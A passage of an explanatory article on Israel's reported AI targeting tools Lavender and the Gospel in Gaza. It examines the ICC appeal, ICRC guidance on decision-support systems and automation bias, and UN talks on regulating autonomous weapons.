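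The ICC tries individuals, not armies or states. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu, his former defence minister Yoav Gallant and the Hamas military commander Mohammed Deif. Hamas was therefore appealing to a court that had also issued a warrant for one of Hamas's own leaders.

Prosecutors could not do much with the film alone, because its speakers are anonymous and, as the IDF complained, it lacks dates and places. The soldiers could be much more useful as witnesses. An officer who could identify one strike and say how many civilian deaths were predicted in the target file would supply the evidence missing from Saul's argument about disproportionate attacks. The officer would probably have to give up some anonymity, at least to the prosecutors.

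The ICC was already under pressure from Washington. Its interim chief prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, told AFP that the Trump administration's attacks on the court came from a misunderstanding of its activities (*US attacks on ICC come from 'misunderstanding'*, 2026). The interview appeared on 11 September, four days before Hamas's appeal, so Niang was not responding to the appeal.

According to i24NEWS's *Israel plans global response to award-winning Gaza War film 'NAZA'* (2026), Israeli officials planned paid advertising and briefings for foreign opinion leaders to win over opinion abroad, and diplomats worried that a film by Israelis would be harder to dismiss than hostile foreign reporting. Netanyahu called the film "a false, misleading, and biased narrative" (Mottram, *NAZA review*, 2026). By early December, neither the ICC nor any foreign government appeared to have responded publicly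 to Hamas's appeal. The court's silence does not mean it has refused, since prosecutors often keep quiet about evidence they are gathering.

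## What has the Red Cross said, and do the rules under negotiation cover these systems?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, has published detailed views on AI in war. Its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, its current guidance and a speech by its chief legal officer to the Security Council all discuss software that recommends targets, but none names Gaza, the Gospel or Lavender.

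### What ICRC officials have said about Gaza

In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight and regulation*, Cordula Droege told the Security Council that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts had brought "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. That description fits both Gaza and Ukraine, and she did not say which she meant. Armies with advanced software usually also have many bombs, so her remark is weak evidence about what AI itself did.

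Swissinfo mentioned Israel's AI systems, and the army's denial, in an article based on an interview with the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, who called for a ban on weapons "beyond human control". In Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons*, ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds urged states to agree a binding treaty by 2026. Both appeals concern autonomous weapons, so neither is a judgement on Lavender.

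In the statement *Israel and the occupied territories*, Spoljaric called the suffering caused by "warfare conducted indiscriminately" in Gaza abhorrent. This was a serious criticism from the ICRC, because under IHL an indiscriminate attack is one that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military target. Like Ben Saul's legal point, the criticism did not depend on the use of AI.

The ICRC normally raises alleged violations with the warring party in private, because it needs the consent of all sides to visit prisoners and reach the wounded. Under rules it published in 2005, it considers condemning a party publicly only if the violations are major and either repeated or likely to recur. Its delegates must have witnessed them, or reliable sources must have established them. Private approaches must have failed, and publicity must be in the interest of the victims.

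Lavender is a difficult case under those rules because delegates can visit a bombed house and ask who lived there, but they can't tell from the rubble what an intelligence officer saw on screen. The ICRC's restraint about the software therefore does not show that it accepts Israel's account, that it has never asked the IDF about the reports, or that it has private proof of wrongdoing.

### The ICRC's general position on military AI

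The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, dated 11 April 2025, starts from existing international humanitarian law, which neither bans nor mentions military AI but binds the people who use it. A commander must decide whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. Software can inform the decision but must not replace it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, its current guidance, takes the same position.

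The ICRC does not object to decision-support systems as such. It says well-designed ones could help an army spare civilians by tracking where they are, recognising protective emblems or helping to choose a less destructive weapon. It also notes that some armies already use computers to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill.

The officers who spoke to +972 said Israel's target files included such estimates. An estimate protects people only if somebody cancels or changes a strike because of it. If the army had already decided to accept 15 or 20 deaths for a junior operative, a more accurate estimate would mostly have helped officers identify which strikes fell within the limit.

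The submission ends with 16 "preliminary recommendations" on decision-support systems. They do not bind states, although several restate legal duties that do. The ICRC says users must never rely on a system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and must check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. The IDF says its analysts do this, but the officers say analysts did not in the weeks after the army approved Lavender's list.

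### The ICRC's warnings and a 20-second check

One of the ICRC's main worries is **automation bias**, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. Stress makes this tendency worse. The officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each target was mainly checking that the person was a man, so he saw almost nothing that could have contradicted the machine. The reported 90% accuracy may have made this bias harder to notice, because an officer who approved every name would still have been right nine times out of ten.

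A short check can't fix poor data. The ICRC says training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because people behave differently. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists frequent changes of address among the features that Lavender reportedly used. If that is right, the war would have made this feature much less useful, since hundreds of thousands of civilians in Gaza fled their homes in October 2023. To discover that someone had been wrongly flagged for moving, a reviewer would have to look into why that person had moved.

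The ICRC also recommends re-testing a system after any change that alters its function or effects. The reported lowering of Lavender's threshold when targets ran short would seem to be such a change.

When a system's outputs are opaque, users cannot work out why it produced a particular result. The ICRC wants developers to show users how a system weighs its data and to let them challenge its recommendations. That would have helped little here, because 20 seconds is too short to read an explanation, let alone test it.

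The ICRC adds that errors can build up when several systems feed into one decision. Lavender marked people, and other software linked them to houses. If each step were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right in only 81% of cases. These numbers are an illustration, since nobody has published an accuracy figure for the house link. Checking only the name would miss errors in that link.

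Armies usually want these tools for their speed, which the ICRC treats as a danger. It recommends "tactical patience", which can mean deliberately slowing down at some points to leave time for thought. Israel could probably have slowed down more. At the early rate of about 430 targets a day, spending half an hour on each would have taken 215 hours a day, or about 27 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Half an hour is an arbitrary figure and some targets would have moved by then, but a man asleep at home would usually still have been there.

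### Is Lavender an autonomous weapon?

States discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva drafted a definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts. It covers an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Gospel and Lavender fall outside this definition because, although they may help identify and select targets, a person approves the target and the air force carries out a separate strike. Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and has no reason to play down the systems' autonomy, agrees that neither is an autonomous weapon.

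The expert group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained a later version of the definition in September 2026. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript published by the United Nations, he said it depended on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that can find and hit people by itself would probably still count if an army added a button for an operator to press first, because it could work without the button. Lavender can't fire, so it doesn't become an autonomous weapon even if an officer approves every name without thinking.

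The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have identified themselves and a broad category from which the system chooses. Lavender looks more like the second case, since the army defined "Hamas operative" and the software reportedly picked out individuals. It still would not meet the definition without a weapon attached. If the army fed Lavender's list directly into drones that attacked without further human action, the combination would be an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC says nobody should use decision-support systems this way.

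The definition therefore doesn't settle when human approval has become a formality. The ICRC describes a "human rubber stamp" as someone who attacks solely because of a system's output, without assessing the other information reasonably available. On that view, a short check may suggest a rubber stamp but doesn't prove it. An officer could properly approve a strike in 20 seconds if colleagues had spent the morning reviewing the file. The IDF says several people are involved before a strike, but the officers said that for junior suspects the army had dropped the requirement to examine the underlying intelligence, so there was often no earlier review to rely on.

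Records of rejected targets would help settle this. If one name in ten was wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 50 randomly chosen names would be about 0.5%. At that error rate, an officer who approved hundreds of men in a row almost certainly missed mistakes. A substantial rejection rate would support the IDF's account, provided officers rejected targets for reasons other than the target being female.

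### Does existing law go far enough?

Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons and argue that existing law is enough. Türkiye took a similar view at the September session, saying that references to human control should not create standards beyond existing international humanitarian law or require constant human control of a weapon.

There is a good case for this position on Lavender, because existing law can be quite demanding even without a new treaty. The duty to verify a target applies whether the name came from an informant or a computer, and an officer who skips a feasible check may already be breaking the law. In *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) applies international humanitarian law to the software as a decision-support system and concludes that complying means slowing decisions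 down, reviewing targets thoroughly and training commanders to understand the technology.

Those who want new rules worry that "feasible" gives armies too much discretion. A commander can say that more time was not available, and outsiders rarely have enough information to dispute this. In its submission to the Secretary-General, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, supports a treaty on autonomous weapons but also wants norms to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force generally. Rajagopal went further and called for a ban on AI targeting in combat.

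The ICRC wants a binding treaty for autonomous weapons, but for decision-support systems it relies mainly on existing law and its own recommendations. It leaves open new legal instruments for these systems "where necessary". For example, it says states must conduct legal reviews of decision-support systems that form part of how they expect to use a weapon, citing Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined that protocol, although it supports such reviews.

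In Gaza, missing evidence seems to be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a rule. Reviewers could easily evade a new minimum review time by leaving a file open on the screen. Requiring militaries to record what each reviewer examined, and to let an independent body inspect those records, would do more to show whether anyone had followed the existing rules.

### Two UN processes

The UN is discussing these technologies in two forums. One covers military AI broadly and has produced no detailed rules. The other is closer to producing rules, but only for autonomous weapons.

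The broader discussion follows resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. This covers decision-support systems, and therefore the Gospel and Lavender. However, the Assembly set no minimum standard for checking a target, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and risks.

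The ICRC and Israel both replied. The UN Secretary-General's report of 5 June 2025 summarised the submissions from states, without affecting their individual positions. Israel did not mention Gaza, and it is unclear how many other governments did.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding. A proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to open negotiations failed. António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

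Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, linked Gaza to these talks in a 2025 article republished by Sharing4Good. It cited reports of increasingly autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and of AI decision-support systems in Gaza, as reasons for new law. How far governments cited Gaza during the negotiations is less clear. The draft definition of autonomous weapons would exclude the Gospel and Lavender as they have been described. Under the 2025 draft, states are to reduce automation bias as much as possible, but only in autonomous weapons.

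The gap would widen if states accepted two additions that the ICRC proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the rest to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and missiles. A family home would not qualify, because it can become a military target only through its use, intended use or location. Under those rules, an autonomous weapon could not attack a person on Lavender's list or bomb his house. If an officer spent 20 seconds approving the same attack, the treaty would not apply, and only general IHL would govern it.

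An army might therefore keep a person in the process mainly to stay outside the treaty. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by covering systems in which human approval is only nominal, but they would need a workable test for nominal approval. They may prefer to start with weapons that attack by themselves, which are easier to define. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, so a treaty could still come before such weapons are widely used.

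Three days after the Geneva decision, Spoljaric (2026) told the Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. The ICRC regards software that influences how an army uses its weapons as part of a "method" of warfare, so her principle covers decision-support systems, even though the Geneva draft does not.
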